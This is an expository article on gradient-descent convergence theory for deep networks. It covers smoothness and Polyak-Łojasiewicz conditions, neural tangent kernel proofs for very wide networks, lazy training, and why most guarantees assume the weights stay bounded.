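# Convergence guarantees for gradient descent in deep networks, and what they assume about the size of the weights

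## What a convergence guarantee says, and why the size of the weights matters

Gradient descent (GD) minimises a function by starting at some point and repeatedly taking a small step in the direction in which the function falls fastest. Augustin-Louis Cauchy suggested it in 1847, and variants of it train most of today's deep neural networks, which are functions with many layers of adjustable numbers called weights. A convergence guarantee is a theorem about where GD ends up, given assumptions about the network, the data and the length of the steps. Its conclusion might be that the error on the training data is below a certain level after a certain number of steps.

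Mathematicians have proved guarantees of this kind for several families of deep networks. Most of the proofs apply only while the weights stay inside a bounded region. Ordinary training doesn't enforce a bound; it usually only shrinks the weights a little at each step.

### The network as a function of its weights

Each layer of a standard network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of further weights (the biases), and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, writes a network with k layers essentially as

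f(x; w) = σₖ(Wₖ ⋯ σ₁(W₁x + b₁) ⋯ + bₖ),

where x is the input and w stands for all the matrices and vectors together. Someone who uses a trained network varies x and leaves w alone. Training does the reverse. The examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) stay fixed, and the training loss

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

measures how badly the network with weights w fits them. A common choice for ℓ is half the squared difference between the output and the target.

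*Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) treats training as solving a system of equations f(xᵢ; w) = yᵢ, one per example, with the weights as unknowns. When there are more weights than equations, the system generally has infinitely many exact solutions, which form continuous curved surfaces instead of isolated points. Such a surface can extend to infinity, which causes much of the difficulty in this subject.

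GD updates the weights by

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ),

where ∇L is the gradient, the vector of partial derivatives of the loss, and η is the step size, which practitioners call the learning rate. Computing the full gradient takes a pass over every example. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) avoids the cost by using the gradient on one randomly chosen example, or a few, which equals the full gradient on average but differs from it at any particular step.

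### Four different conclusions

"Gradient descent converges" can mean any of four things:

- The loss falls: L(wₜ₊₁) ≤ L(wₜ) at every step.
- The gradient becomes small. A point where it is exactly zero is a stationary point, and may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle.
- The weights approach one point w\*.
- The loss reaches its global minimum, the lowest value it takes anywhere, or comes arbitrarily close to it.

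Even in a network with two weights, GD can converge without reaching a global minimum. Let f(x) = abx, with no activation or biases, and train it on the single example x = 1 with target 1. The loss is L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)², and its global minimisers are all the points with ab = 1. Start GD at (1, −1) with step size 0.1. The weights move to (0.8, −0.8), then to about (0.67, −0.67), and on towards (0, 0). The loss falls at every step, the gradient shrinks to zero and the weights converge, but (0, 0) is a saddle with loss ½, while the global minimum is 0. At small step sizes, this happens only from starting points on the line b = −a, so a random start would almost surely avoid it, but a theorem still has to account for the possibility. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about neural-network losses in general, that a small gradient need not imply a global optimum.

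The loss can also approach its infimum without the weights converging. On the one-variable loss e⁻ʷ, for example, GD increases w forever, but more and more slowly. The loss and gradient tend to zero while w tends to infinity.

Bounded weights do not by themselves guarantee that gradient descent converges to a single point. According to *Convergence of linesearch and trust-region methods using the Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz inequality*, classical theory for descent methods ensures only that subsequences of the iterates approach stationary points, so the whole sequence might keep moving among several of them. Stanisław Łojasiewicz showed in the early 1980s that for analytic losses, which equal their own Taylor series near every point, a bounded path of continuous-time descent has a single limit. Absil, Mahony and Andrews (2005), in *Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost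 Functions*, extended this result to step-by-step methods whose iterates stay bounded and satisfy natural descent conditions. The result does not cover networks with the popular ReLU activation, max(0, z), because its kink at zero puts them outside the analytic class.

### The descent lemma

The proof that the loss falls rests on one assumption, that the gradient does not change too abruptly. Suppose there is a number β such that

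‖∇L(v) − ∇L(w)‖ ≤ β‖v − w‖ for all w and v.

The smallest such β is the smoothness constant. For a twice-differentiable loss, it is the largest absolute curvature, which is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives).

The derivation, which Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, give in full, takes a few lines. Follow the loss along the straight segment from w to v. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, its departure from the linear prediction is

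L(v) − L(w) − ⟨∇L(w), v − w⟩ = ∫₀¹ ⟨∇L(w + s(v − w)) − ∇L(w), v − w⟩ ds.

Smoothness caps the integrand at sβ‖v − w‖², so the integral is at most (β/2)‖v − w‖². Now let v be the point GD moves to, v = w − η∇L(w). Substituting gives the descent lemma:

L(w − η∇L(w)) ≤ L(w) − η(1 − βη/2)‖∇L(w)‖².

If η is below 2/β, the factor in brackets is positive and the loss falls unless the gradient is zero. At η = 1/β the drop is at least ‖∇L(w)‖²/(2β).

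Over the first t steps, the loss drops by a total of L(w₀) − L(wₜ). Adding up the drops therefore bounds the gradient. In the form Telgarsky gives, the smallest squared gradient norm in those steps is at most (2β/t)(L(w₀) − L(wₜ)). If the loss is non-negative, the total drop is at most L(w₀), so getting the gradient norm below ε takes at most about 2βL(w₀)/ε² steps. The step size and the rate both depend on β, so the argument requires β to be finite.

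### From a small gradient to a global minimum

To reach the global minimum one needs something that rules out saddles and poor local minima. Convexity would do it, but over-parameterised networks lack convexity even close to their solutions, as Liu and colleagues show: a convex loss would need a flat set of minimisers, and theirs is curved. The usual substitute is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality,

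½‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ μ(L(w) − L\*) for all w,

where L\* is the lowest value of the loss and μ is a positive constant. The gradient can vanish only where the loss equals L\*, so every stationary point is a global minimiser. Boris Polyak and Łojasiewicz each published the condition in 1963, and it owes its present name to Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*. They proved that it is weaker than the main alternatives then in use for fast convergence, and that it permits some non-convex functions, such as x² + 3 sin²x.

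Put the PL inequality into the descent lemma with η ≤ 1/β. The drop in one step is at least (η/2)‖∇L(w)‖², hence at least ημ(L(w) − L\*), and so

L(wₜ) − L\* ≤ (1 − ημ)ᵗ (L(w₀) − L\*).

The excess loss decreases geometrically, by a constant factor per step, which researchers in optimisation call linear convergence. With η = 1/β the factor is 1 − μ/β, so if β/μ is 100, the excess halves about every 69 steps. If μ is very small, the guarantee still holds but is of little practical use. Francis Bach raised this objection while the 2016 paper was in preparation, according to *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, a retrospective on that work by Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026).

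Geometric decrease also limits how far the weights move. The descent lemma implies ‖∇L(w)‖² ≤ 2β(L(w) − L\*), since otherwise one step of size 1/β would take the loss below its minimum. Each step therefore has length at most √(2(L(w) − L\*)/β), and this bound shrinks geometrically along with the loss. The step lengths sum to at most 2√(2β(L(w₀) − L\*))/μ, so the weights converge to a point at a finite distance from the start. Polyak's 1963 paper already contains this conclusion.

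For networks, this means the two conditions need to hold only in a ball of roughly that radius around the starting point. Liu and colleagues use this local form of the inequality, which they call PL\*, and the proofs for very wide networks establish it near the initial weights.

### Why the two conditions fail over the whole weight space

Telgarsky calls smoothness "trivially false" for ReLU networks because the activation is not differentiable everywhere. Even with smooth activations, the layers multiply one another, so the derivative with respect to one layer's weights contains the weights of the others, and the curvature can grow as the weights grow. No single β bounds the curvature over the whole space, although a twice continuously differentiable loss always has a finite largest curvature on a closed and bounded region. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks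 via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (2026) identifies the lack of a global bound as a well-known obstacle to proving a general rate at which GD approaches a stationary point, whatever the architecture, data or starting weights. It describes such a rate as "conspicuously missing" from earlier work, although there are many results on global minima under a "patchwork of assumptions".

The PL inequality fails for typical deep networks because they have stationary points that are not global minimisers, as Karimi and colleagues acknowledged in 2016. One such point anywhere in weight space is enough to break it. The inequality can also fail without such points. Logistic regression, the standard linear method for classifying examples into two groups, has a convex loss that satisfies the inequality on every bounded set but not on the whole space, because far out the loss can flatten faster than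 the inequality allows. Karimi and colleagues treat this as a minor matter because the geometric rate still applies if the iterates remain bounded. But a loss like e⁻ʷ approaches its lowest value only as w goes to infinity, so iterates that drive the loss towards that value cannot remain bounded.

Some convergence proofs for SGD also make an assumption that requires bounded weights. In 2016 Karimi and colleagues showed that SGD with a constant step size η reduces the expected excess loss geometrically to a floor of βC²η/(4μ), and that with suitably decreasing steps the excess is at most βC²/(2tμ²) after t steps. Here C² bounds the average squared gradient on a single example at every point the algorithm visits. Ten years later they listed this assumption among the criticisms of their paper, because the PL inequality makes the gradient unbounded over the whole space, so no such C exists. Both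 assumptions can hold if the iterates stay in a bounded set. They suggest instead bounding only the variance of the stochastic gradient, which avoids the contradiction.

Choosing a safe step size requires β, a finite β requires a region that contains the path, and the path depends on the step size. A proof has to break this circularity somewhere. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) does so in a case with two scalar weights, using direct algebra to show that the update maps an interval into itself, so the weights never leave it. The gradient is therefore well behaved along the path, and by the classical theorem, GD converges to a stationary point. The only problematic stationary point is the origin, but the starting loss is already lower than the loss there, so GD must converge to the global minimum. No such algebra is available for general architectures. *Convergence of Gradient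 Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) instead derives a bounded path from a condition on the direction of the gradient relative to a reference stationary point, then evaluates β on the resulting ball.

### The two-weight network in detail

For L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)², the gradient is (ab − 1)(b, a), and the Hessian has b² and a² on its diagonal and 2ab − 1 off it. At any global minimiser, ab = 1 and the Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity* for the more general problem in which a and b are vectors. The eigenvector for 0 points along the curve ab = 1, where the loss does not change, and the eigenvector for a² + b² is perpendicular to the curve.

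Near a minimum, one GD step multiplies a small error in the direction across the curve by about 1 − η(a² + b²). The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so η must be below 2/(a² + b²). Every row of the table below describes the same function, f(x) = x.

| Minimum (a, b) | Largest curvature, a² + b² | Step sizes at which it is stable |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | below 1 |
| (2, 0.5) | 4.25 | below about 0.47 |
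| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | below about 0.02 |
| (100, 0.01) | about 10,000 | below about 0.0002 |

The curve ab = 1 is unbounded, so the table could be continued indefinitely, and no positive step size suits every minimum. If we restrict the weights to the disc a² + b² ≤ R², the largest curvature is 1 + 3R²/2, at the edge where b = −a. For R = 10 this gives β = 151, and the descent lemma covers every step with η below about 0.013 that stays in the disc.

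The PL inequality also depends on a² + b². Half the squared gradient equals (a² + b²) times the loss, so the inequality holds with μ = c on any region where a² + b² ≥ c. It fails at the origin. In this example, the standard proof therefore requires the path to avoid both large weights, which break smoothness, and small weights, which break the PL inequality. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) shows that, for networks that multiply a chain of scalar weights, the largest workable step size falls as the chain gets longer. With m weights and target 1, even the flattest minimum, where every weight is 1 or −1, has curvature m.

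GD can still converge when the nearest minimum is unstable. Suppose it starts at (10, 0.11) with η = 0.03, which is above the limit of 0.02. The error ab − 1 goes from 0.1 to about −0.2, then 0.4, then −0.8, and in these three steps the loss rises from 0.005 to 0.32. Yet Wang and colleagues proved that, for almost every starting point and step sizes up to roughly twice the classical limit, GD on this problem still finds a global minimum, and one with a² + b² ≤ 2/η. Here that bound is about 67, so GD leaves the sharp minimum nearby and settles at a flatter one. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, later found the exact step size above which GD almost never converges to any minimiser, which is about 0.04 for starts near (10, 0.1). Close to this threshold, arbitrarily small changes in the starting point can send GD to minimisers with arbitrarily large weights,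 or to the saddle at the origin.

The descent lemma's condition is therefore sufficient but stricter than necessary. But the results here that go beyond it rely on the exact algebra of a very simple model, and nobody has comparable formulas for a general deep network.

### Three ways to treat the size of the weights

A training procedure can limit the size of the weights, discourage large weights, or do neither. Plain GD and SGD do neither, and update the weights using only the gradients of the training loss.

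To discourage large weights, one can add an L2 penalty to the loss and minimise L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the weight norm, the Euclidean length of the weight vector, and λ sets the strength. The penalty contributes λw to the gradient, and the GD update becomes

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)wₜ − η∇L(wₜ).

Decoupled weight decay multiplies the weights by (1 − ηλ), separately from the update computed from the training loss. Under plain GD, this is equivalent to adding an L2 penalty to the loss. The two differ under optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each coordinate of the gradient, including the penalty's contribution, but do not rescale decoupled decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the factor is 0.9999, so decay shrinks the weights by only 0.01% per step, which a large gradient can easily outweigh. Neither method confines the weights to a fixed radius.

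A hard constraint requires the weights to lie in a fixed set, such as the ball ‖w‖ ≤ R. Algorithms usually enforce this by projection, which replaces the weights with the nearest point in the set whenever a step lands outside it.

The three treatments lead to different problems in the two-weight network. With no penalty or constraint, every point on the curve ab = 1 is a solution. A penalty with λ = 0.1 leaves just two minimisers, at about (0.95, 0.95) and (−0.95, −0.95), where the product is 0.9 instead of 1. The constraint a² + b² ≤ 4 keeps only the part of the curve inside the disc. Projecting (10, 0.1) onto that disc gives about (2, 0.02), whose product is 0.04, so a single projection can turn a perfect fit into a poor one. A constraint with R² below 2 would exclude every perfect fit. A theorem about constrained training therefore covers a different algorithm from plain gradient descent,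 and possibly a different minimum.

### What it means for the weights to stabilise

People who train networks often observe that the weights "stabilise", but this alone doesn't show that a constraint would have made no difference. "Stabilise" can mean three things. The weights may stay bounded, so that ‖wₜ‖ ≤ R for some R and every t. Their norm may approach a fixed value, or the weights themselves may approach a single w\*.

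If the weights converge, their norm converges, and if their norm converges, the weights stay bounded. Neither converse holds. A point that circles the origin has a constant norm but never converges. GD can also stay bounded without converging. Liang and Montúfar prove that on the two-weight problem, for any fixed step size below 1 and any cycle length, there are starting points from which GD repeats a cycle of that length forever. SGD with a constant step size typically keeps fluctuating, because the gradient on a single example need not be zero where the average gradient is.

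Bounded weights are enough for the descent lemma if the region also contains the segments between successive iterates. But the radius must be known in advance, because β depends on it and the permitted step size depends on β. Any run that stops after finitely many steps without overflowing has kept its weights inside some ball, but measuring the radius afterwards does not show that the step size was small enough for that ball. Bounded weights are not enough for the PL inequality, which must hold throughout the region the weights visit, because a bounded region can still contain a saddle. Whether theorems that need bounded weights describe training that does not enforce a bound therefore depends on where the bound comes from, how large it is, and what else the theorem assumes inside it.

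## Guarantees for very wide networks whose weights barely move

In 2018, several groups proved that GD can drive the training error of a deep network to zero with no penalty or constraint on the weights, provided every layer has a very large number of neurons. GD fits the data almost perfectly before the weights move far from their random starting values, so its whole path lies in a small ball around those values. This bound on the weights follows from assumptions about only the width, the data, the random start and the step size.

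### The neural tangent kernel

Take the squared-error loss L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)², leaving out the factor 1/n. Let r be the vector of the n errors f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ, and let J be the matrix whose i-th row is the gradient of f(xᵢ; w) with respect to all the weights. The gradient of the loss is then Jᵀr, and a small GD step changes the errors to approximately

rₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηK(wₜ))rₜ, where K(w) = J(w)J(w)ᵀ.

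The n × n matrix K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). Its entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the network's gradients on examples i and j. If this entry is large, a step that changes the output on one example also changes it on the other.

The smallest eigenvalue of K, written λ, determines how fast the slowest part of the error shrinks. It is also a PL constant, because the squared gradient norm is rᵀKr, which is at least λ‖r‖² = 2λL, so ½‖∇L‖² ≥ λL. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx with one example, K is the single number a² + b², the same constant that appeared in the PL inequality for that network.

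### How the argument closes

The proofs of 2018 and 2019 share a pattern with four steps.

1. At the random start, λ is at least some λ₀ > 0 with high probability. Each entry of K is a sum over a huge number of random weights, so it lies close to a fixed value that depends only on the inputs and the architecture. The matrix of these fixed values has no zero eigenvalue if the data are not degenerate. (If two inputs coincide, two rows of J are equal and λ = 0. No network can fit different targets on identical inputs anyway.)
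2. As long as λ stays above λ₀/2, every step with a small enough η multiplies the length of the error vector by at most about 1 − ηλ₀/2.
3. Each step has length at most η‖J‖‖r‖, so the total distance is finite, as under the PL inequality. It is at most R = 2‖J‖‖r₀‖/λ₀, where ‖J‖ stands for its largest value along the way.
4. If the network is wide enough, K changes so little within distance R of the start that λ cannot fall below λ₀/2 there.

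Steps 2 and 3 rely on step 4, which applies only inside the ball, so the proof must also show that the weights never leave it. If they did, there would be a first step that took them out. At every point before that step, λ would be at least λ₀/2, so the errors would shrink at the geometric rate, and the steps up to and including that one would add up to less than R. The weights would then still be inside the ball, which is a contradiction. Zou, Cao and colleagues (2019) use the same structure in *Gradient descent optimizes over-parameterized deep ReLU networks*. They find a region with good properties, prove convergence for a path that stays in it, and then verify that the path never leaves.

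A small example shows what width contributes to step 4. Let f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼbⱼx, which is the sum of m copies of the two-weight network divided by √m, with all 2m weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. On the single example x = 1, K equals the squared weight norm divided by m, which is close to 2 at the start. If the initial error is 1, the weight vector has to move about 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, whatever the width. But the weight norm is about √(2m), so moving this distance has a smaller relative effect on K as m grows. It can change K by about 10% when m is 100, by 1% when m is 10,000 and by 0.1% when m is a million. At m = 10,000, the typical weight, whose size is around 1, moves by 0.005.

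The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the width needed for n examples. Suppose that each output's gradient has length of order 1 and changes by order R/√m over the ball. Each entry of K then changes by order R/√m, so K as a whole changes by at most order nR/√m. Both ‖J‖ and ‖r₀‖ can be of order √n, so R is of order n/λ₀. Keeping nR/√m below λ₀/2 therefore takes a width m of order n⁴/λ₀⁴. Apart from the effect of depth, this is the leading term in the theorem in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2018).

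### What the early theorems proved

Jacot and colleagues studied the limit of infinite width, with training in continuous time rather than discrete steps. They proved that as the layers widen, the kernel at random initialization converges to a fixed matrix and stays at that limit over any finite period of training. They also proved that this matrix has only positive eigenvalues when the inputs lie on a sphere, the activation isn't a polynomial and the network has at least one hidden layer. With squared error, the component of the error along each eigenvector then decays exponentially at a rate given by the corresponding eigenvalue. Du and colleagues observed that this left open whether a network of finite width reaches a global minimum under GD.

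Du and colleagues settled that question for smooth activations. Their theorem for plain fully connected networks requires a width of order 2^O(H) · n⁴/λ₀⁴, where H is the number of layers, and a step size that also shrinks exponentially with H. The exponential arises because a deviation of the first layer's kernel from its limit can grow by a constant factor at each later layer. If it doubled each time, twenty layers would magnify it about a million times. In a residual network, each layer adds a small correction to its input instead of replacing it. When the corrections are scaled by 1/H, the deviation grows by at most (1 + c/H)^H, which never exceeds eᶜ, where c is a constant. The required width for residual networks is therefore polynomial, roughly n⁴H², ignoring quantities that depend only on the data.

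Du and colleagues interpreted this contrast as an advantage of residual networks. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) disagreed in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, because they had proved that a width polynomial in depth is enough for plain networks too. The exponential factor therefore comes from the method of proof, and Du and colleagues noted that it might be avoidable for particular activations such as ReLU.

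The descent lemma does not apply to ReLU networks, so Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved two other inequalities that hold near the random start. The first is a lower bound on the squared gradient proportional to the loss, as in the PL inequality. The second, which they call semi-smoothness, replaces the descent lemma. It has an extra error term from neurons switching between zero and non-zero output, and this term matters less as the network widens. If no weight matrix moves by more than ω in spectral norm (the most a matrix can stretch a vector of length 1), at most about mHω^(2/3) of a layer's m neurons switch. Their theorem covers both GD and SGD and assumes only that any two inputs are at least some distance φ apart. They left the width as an unspecified polynomial and did not try to make it small.

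Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, give the width required by Allen-Zhu and colleagues as n²⁴H¹²/φ⁸, while Du and colleagues had given it as n³⁰H³⁰. Under the same assumptions as Allen-Zhu and colleagues, Zou and Gu reduced the required width to n⁸H¹²/φ⁴ for GD by proving a stronger lower bound on the gradient and a tighter bound on the length of the path. For SGD, their requirement still grows as n¹⁷. The table omits constants, logarithms and the number of outputs.

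| Theorem | Setting | Width of each layer | Factor from n alone, for n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Plain, smooth activation | 2^O(H) · n⁴/λ₀⁴ | 10¹² |
| Du and colleagues | Residual, smooth activation | about n⁴H² | 10¹² |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | ReLU | n²⁴H¹²/φ⁸ | 10⁷² |
| Zou and colleagues | ReLU, logistic loss | n¹⁴H¹⁶/φ⁴ | 10⁴² |
| Zou and Gu | ReLU | n⁸H¹²/φ⁴ | 10²⁴ |

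In the last row, the n⁸ factor for 1,000 examples is (10³)⁸ = 10²⁴ neurons in every layer. Two neighbouring layers of that width have 10⁴⁸ weights between them, 10³⁶ times as many as a network with a trillion weights. Ten hidden layers would raise the required width by a further factor of 10¹².

The bounds in the first two rows can grow faster with the number of examples, n, than they appear to, because λ₀ can shrink as n increases. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Zou and Gu proved that λ₀ is at least a constant times φ/n². If it were no larger than that, n⁴/λ₀⁴ would become n¹²/φ⁴, or 10³⁶/φ⁴ for 1,000 examples.

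All these widths are sufficient conditions, so the theorems don't imply that GD fails on narrower networks. The required width fell from n²⁴ to n⁸ within a year under the same assumptions, which suggests that much of the requirement came from loose estimates in the proofs.

### A PL inequality on most of the weight space

Liu and colleagues recast these results in terms of the geometry of the loss. The PL inequality fails where K has a zero eigenvalue, which happens where the n rows of J are linearly dependent. With P weights, this dependence typically requires the weights to satisfy P − n + 1 separate conditions, so the set where it occurs has that many fewer dimensions than the whole weight space. With a single training example (n = 1), all P entries of its gradient must be zero, which typically happens only at isolated points. In the two-weight network, the only such point is the origin.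 The difference in dimension grows as the weights increasingly outnumber the examples, and away from this set the inequality holds with some positive constant. When there are fewer weights than examples, K always has a zero eigenvalue, so this argument gives no guarantee.

This dimension count is a heuristic. It doesn't show that GD avoids the neighbourhood of the bad set, where the constant is tiny and convergence is slow. The theorem of Liu and colleagues uses only the local form, PL\*, in a ball of radius order 1/μ around the start. It guarantees that the ball contains a global minimiser, and it covers SGD as well as GD. They apply the theorem to wide networks by showing that the output's second derivatives are of order 1/√m near the start, so λ changes only by order 1/√m.

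Liu and colleagues also showed that the PL inequality can hold without a nearly constant kernel. Wide networks have a nearly constant kernel if their output layer is linear. Applying a nonlinear function to the output can make the kernel vary considerably, but the inequality still holds if the function is well behaved. For networks with too few weights to fit the data exactly, they proposed a weaker condition, in which the inequality holds only while the loss is above some threshold. They conjecture that many large systems satisfy this condition until training stops.

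### The lazy-training objection

If K hardly changes, the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights,

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ⟨∇f(x; w₀), w − w₀⟩.

The gradient at the start acts as a fixed list of many features of the input x, and training only adjusts their coefficients. Lénaïc Chizat, Edouard Oyallon and Francis Bach named this lazy training in 2019. They argued that it comes from the scale of the network's output and that width is only one way to produce it. They also found that convolutional networks for image recognition performed worse when trained lazily, and concluded that lazy training was unlikely to explain the success of deep learning.

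The two-weight network can be made lazy by scaling up its output, without adding neurons. Suppose the output is αab, the target is 1, and training starts from (a, b) = (1, 0) with very small steps. With α = 1, the weights end at about (1.27, 0.79), and a² + b² rises from 1 to 2.24. With α = 100, they end at about (1.00005, 0.01), and a² + b² rises by only 0.02%. Both runs fit the target perfectly, but the gradient's direction barely changes in the second.

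Training in the lazy regime can also need far more data than training outside it. Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2025, *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*) compare the two on the XOR problem, where the label depends on whether two of the d input coordinates have equal signs. Guarantees in the lazy regime require about d² examples and d² steps. They prove that SGD with a very large step size, on a network with one hidden layer, constant width and a quadratic activation, reaches perfect test accuracy after about log d steps with a number of examples roughly proportional to d. The gap between the regimes is clear, though the problem is stylised and the activation suits it.

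One of several replies from supporters of the wide-network theorems draws on a remark by Jacot and colleagues. They noted that although each hidden neuron changes less as the width grows, the neurons' combined change remains significant, and the lower layers do contribute to the fit. Their formula for the limiting kernel has one term for the last layer's learning and another for the learning of the layers below. The remark is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the kernel containing both terms stays fixed during training.

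Allen-Zhu and colleagues conceded that in practice the weights often leave the ball in which their proof works. They examined the loss along actual SGD runs that trained residual and other convolutional networks to classify small images, and found that the gradient remained large relative to the loss and negative curvature was mild. If that holds generally, the two inequalities may be true over a much larger region than anyone has proved. But the evidence consists of plots along two directions at selected points, in a space with very many dimensions.

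A narrower defence is that the theorems concern training error, so they hold whether or not the network learns useful features. Du and colleagues said that their result does not address performance on new data, and that existing guarantees for new data covered only cases where kernel methods also succeed. This defence does not resolve the main difficulty for bounded weights, which is that a ball cannot bound the weights in real training if they leave it.

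### Wider balls and narrower networks

Taheri and colleagues let the weights move further, in classification with the logistic loss and smooth activations. For any weights w\* with a small training loss at distance ρ from the start, they require the width to be at least (6ρ)^(6H+4) times a constant that depends on depth, where H is now the number of hidden layers. GD then stays within a distance of order ρ from the start, and its loss after T steps is at most 4ρ²/(ηT). The permitted distance therefore grows with the width m as m^(1/(6H+4)), whereas earlier results in this line held it constant.

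This distance grows slowly with width. Doubling it requires 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the width in a network with one hidden layer, and about four million times in a network with three. In experiments by Taheri and colleagues, the distance the weights actually travelled stayed roughly constant as the width increased, and sometimes fell.

The same theorem needs much less width when the classes are well separated. Suppose the linear approximation at the start of training can classify every training example correctly with a margin of at least γ. Then ρ is of order log(n)/γ, and the required width depends on n only through powers of log n, though these powers are high. For 1,000 examples and γ = 1, leaving out constants, (log n)^(6H+4) is about 2.5 × 10⁸ with one hidden layer and about 3 × 10¹⁸ with three.

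Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, removed the depth from the exponent. Their theorem covers ReLU networks under the same kind of margin assumption, with a width of order H¹⁶/γ⁸ up to logarithms. They prove that all the iterates stay near a reference set of weights that has low loss and is close to the initial weights. They also bound the error on new data by about H⁶/(nγ²), which matches the best known rate for kernel classifiers except for the dependence on depth. With three layers, H¹⁶ is about 4.3 × 10⁷, and a margin of 0.1 multiplies this by 10⁸. The margin depends on the labels and may be very small if they follow no pattern, so these results do not replace the earlier theorems, which allow arbitrary targets.

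### Replacing the ball with a probability bound

Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, dispense with the ball. Their training procedure is not GD or SGD. It is Langevin dynamics, a continuous-time form of gradient descent with added random noise, combined with an L2 penalty:

dw = −∇L(w) dt − τΛw dt + √(2τ) dB.

Here L is the mean squared error, B is Brownian motion and the temperature τ sets the strength of the noise. The diagonal matrix Λ contains the inverses of the variances from which the initial weights were drawn. The strength of the penalty is therefore set so that, if there were no loss to minimise, the pull towards zero would exactly balance the noise and the weights would keep their initial distribution.

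With the loss L included, the long-run probability density is proportional to the initial density times e^(−L/τ). An analogue of the second law of thermodynamics for processes of this kind limits how far the distribution at any time can be from the initial one. Tsipory and colleagues use this limit to show that an event that is sufficiently improbable at the start stays improbable throughout training. For small τ, an initial probability p can rise to at most about p^(cτ), up to a constant factor, where c is a positive constant.

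They apply this to the event that the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK is too small. At random initialization, this event has probability at most about e^(−cm/(n log n)). Raising this bound to a power proportional to τ gives a small number only if the width m exceeds n/τ by logarithmic factors. At such widths, the eigenvalue stays large with high probability, so the expected loss falls exponentially. The argument does not require the weights to stay near their initial values.

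The noise prevents the loss from reaching zero. For a fixed number of layers and the usual scaling of the weights, the expected loss falls to a floor of order τn with one hidden layer and τn² with more, so a smaller target loss requires a lower temperature and hence a wider network. For a fixed target, the width is of order n² with one hidden layer and n³ with more, again up to logarithms. Tsipory and colleagues cite earlier proofs for noiseless training that need only n^(5/3) and n². With 1,000 examples, the new powers are 10⁶ and 10⁹, compared with 10⁵ and 10⁶ for the earlier proofs. The new proof needs the extra width to relax the requirement that the weights stay near their starting values.

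With one hidden layer, the loss can still reach zero if training continues after the noise is switched off at a suitable time. The proof for this second phase again uses a ball, centred on the weights at the moment the noise stopped. The theorems also require activation functions that are smooth and, in the last hidden layer, bounded, which excludes ReLU.

The proof doesn't rule out lazy behaviour, so Tsipory and colleagues tested for it in a network with one hidden layer. Under noisy training the matrix J turned substantially away from its initial direction, while the loss levelled off at a value proportional to τ, as the theorem predicts. Without noise the network stayed close to the lazy regime. They could not extend their proof to the mean-field scaling, under which a network's features can change even at infinite width.

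## Guarantees for networks whose weights move far

The proofs for very wide networks keep the weights so close to their starting values that the kernel hardly changes. Yuqing Wang's *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (June 2026) does not require this, and its theorem covers transformers. From almost every starting point, gradient descent with a small enough fixed step brings the gradient below a chosen tolerance ε, and the weights stay within a certain ball until then.

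The theorem applies to residual networks with H blocks. A block can be an ordinary feedforward layer, a convolution or an attention layer, which lets each position in a sequence use information from the others. In a pre-normalised transformer, each block first rescales its input to a standard size. The activations must be analytic, which allows tanh and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) but excludes ReLU. The loss is half the squared error averaged over n examples, whose inputs and outputs both have d coordinates.

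### Smoothness and a PL constant that vary with the weights

In place of a single smoothness constant, Wang uses a polynomial S with positive coefficients:

‖∇L(v) − ∇L(w)‖ ≤ S · ‖v − w‖.

S is a function of the norms of the weight matrices, using the larger of each matrix's norms at v and w. Sums, products and compositions of well-behaved blocks preserve this property, so one only needs to check each block separately. For the two-weight network f(x) = abx, one can take S = 1 + (3/2)(a² + b²). Any bound on the weights gives a constant upper bound β on S, and the descent lemma then applies.

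The second ingredient is a PL-type inequality whose constant depends on the current weights:

½‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ (μ(w)/n) L(w),

where μ(w) is the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK at w. The wide-network proofs keep this eigenvalue above a fixed level. Wang proves only that it is positive at every step, which takes far less width.

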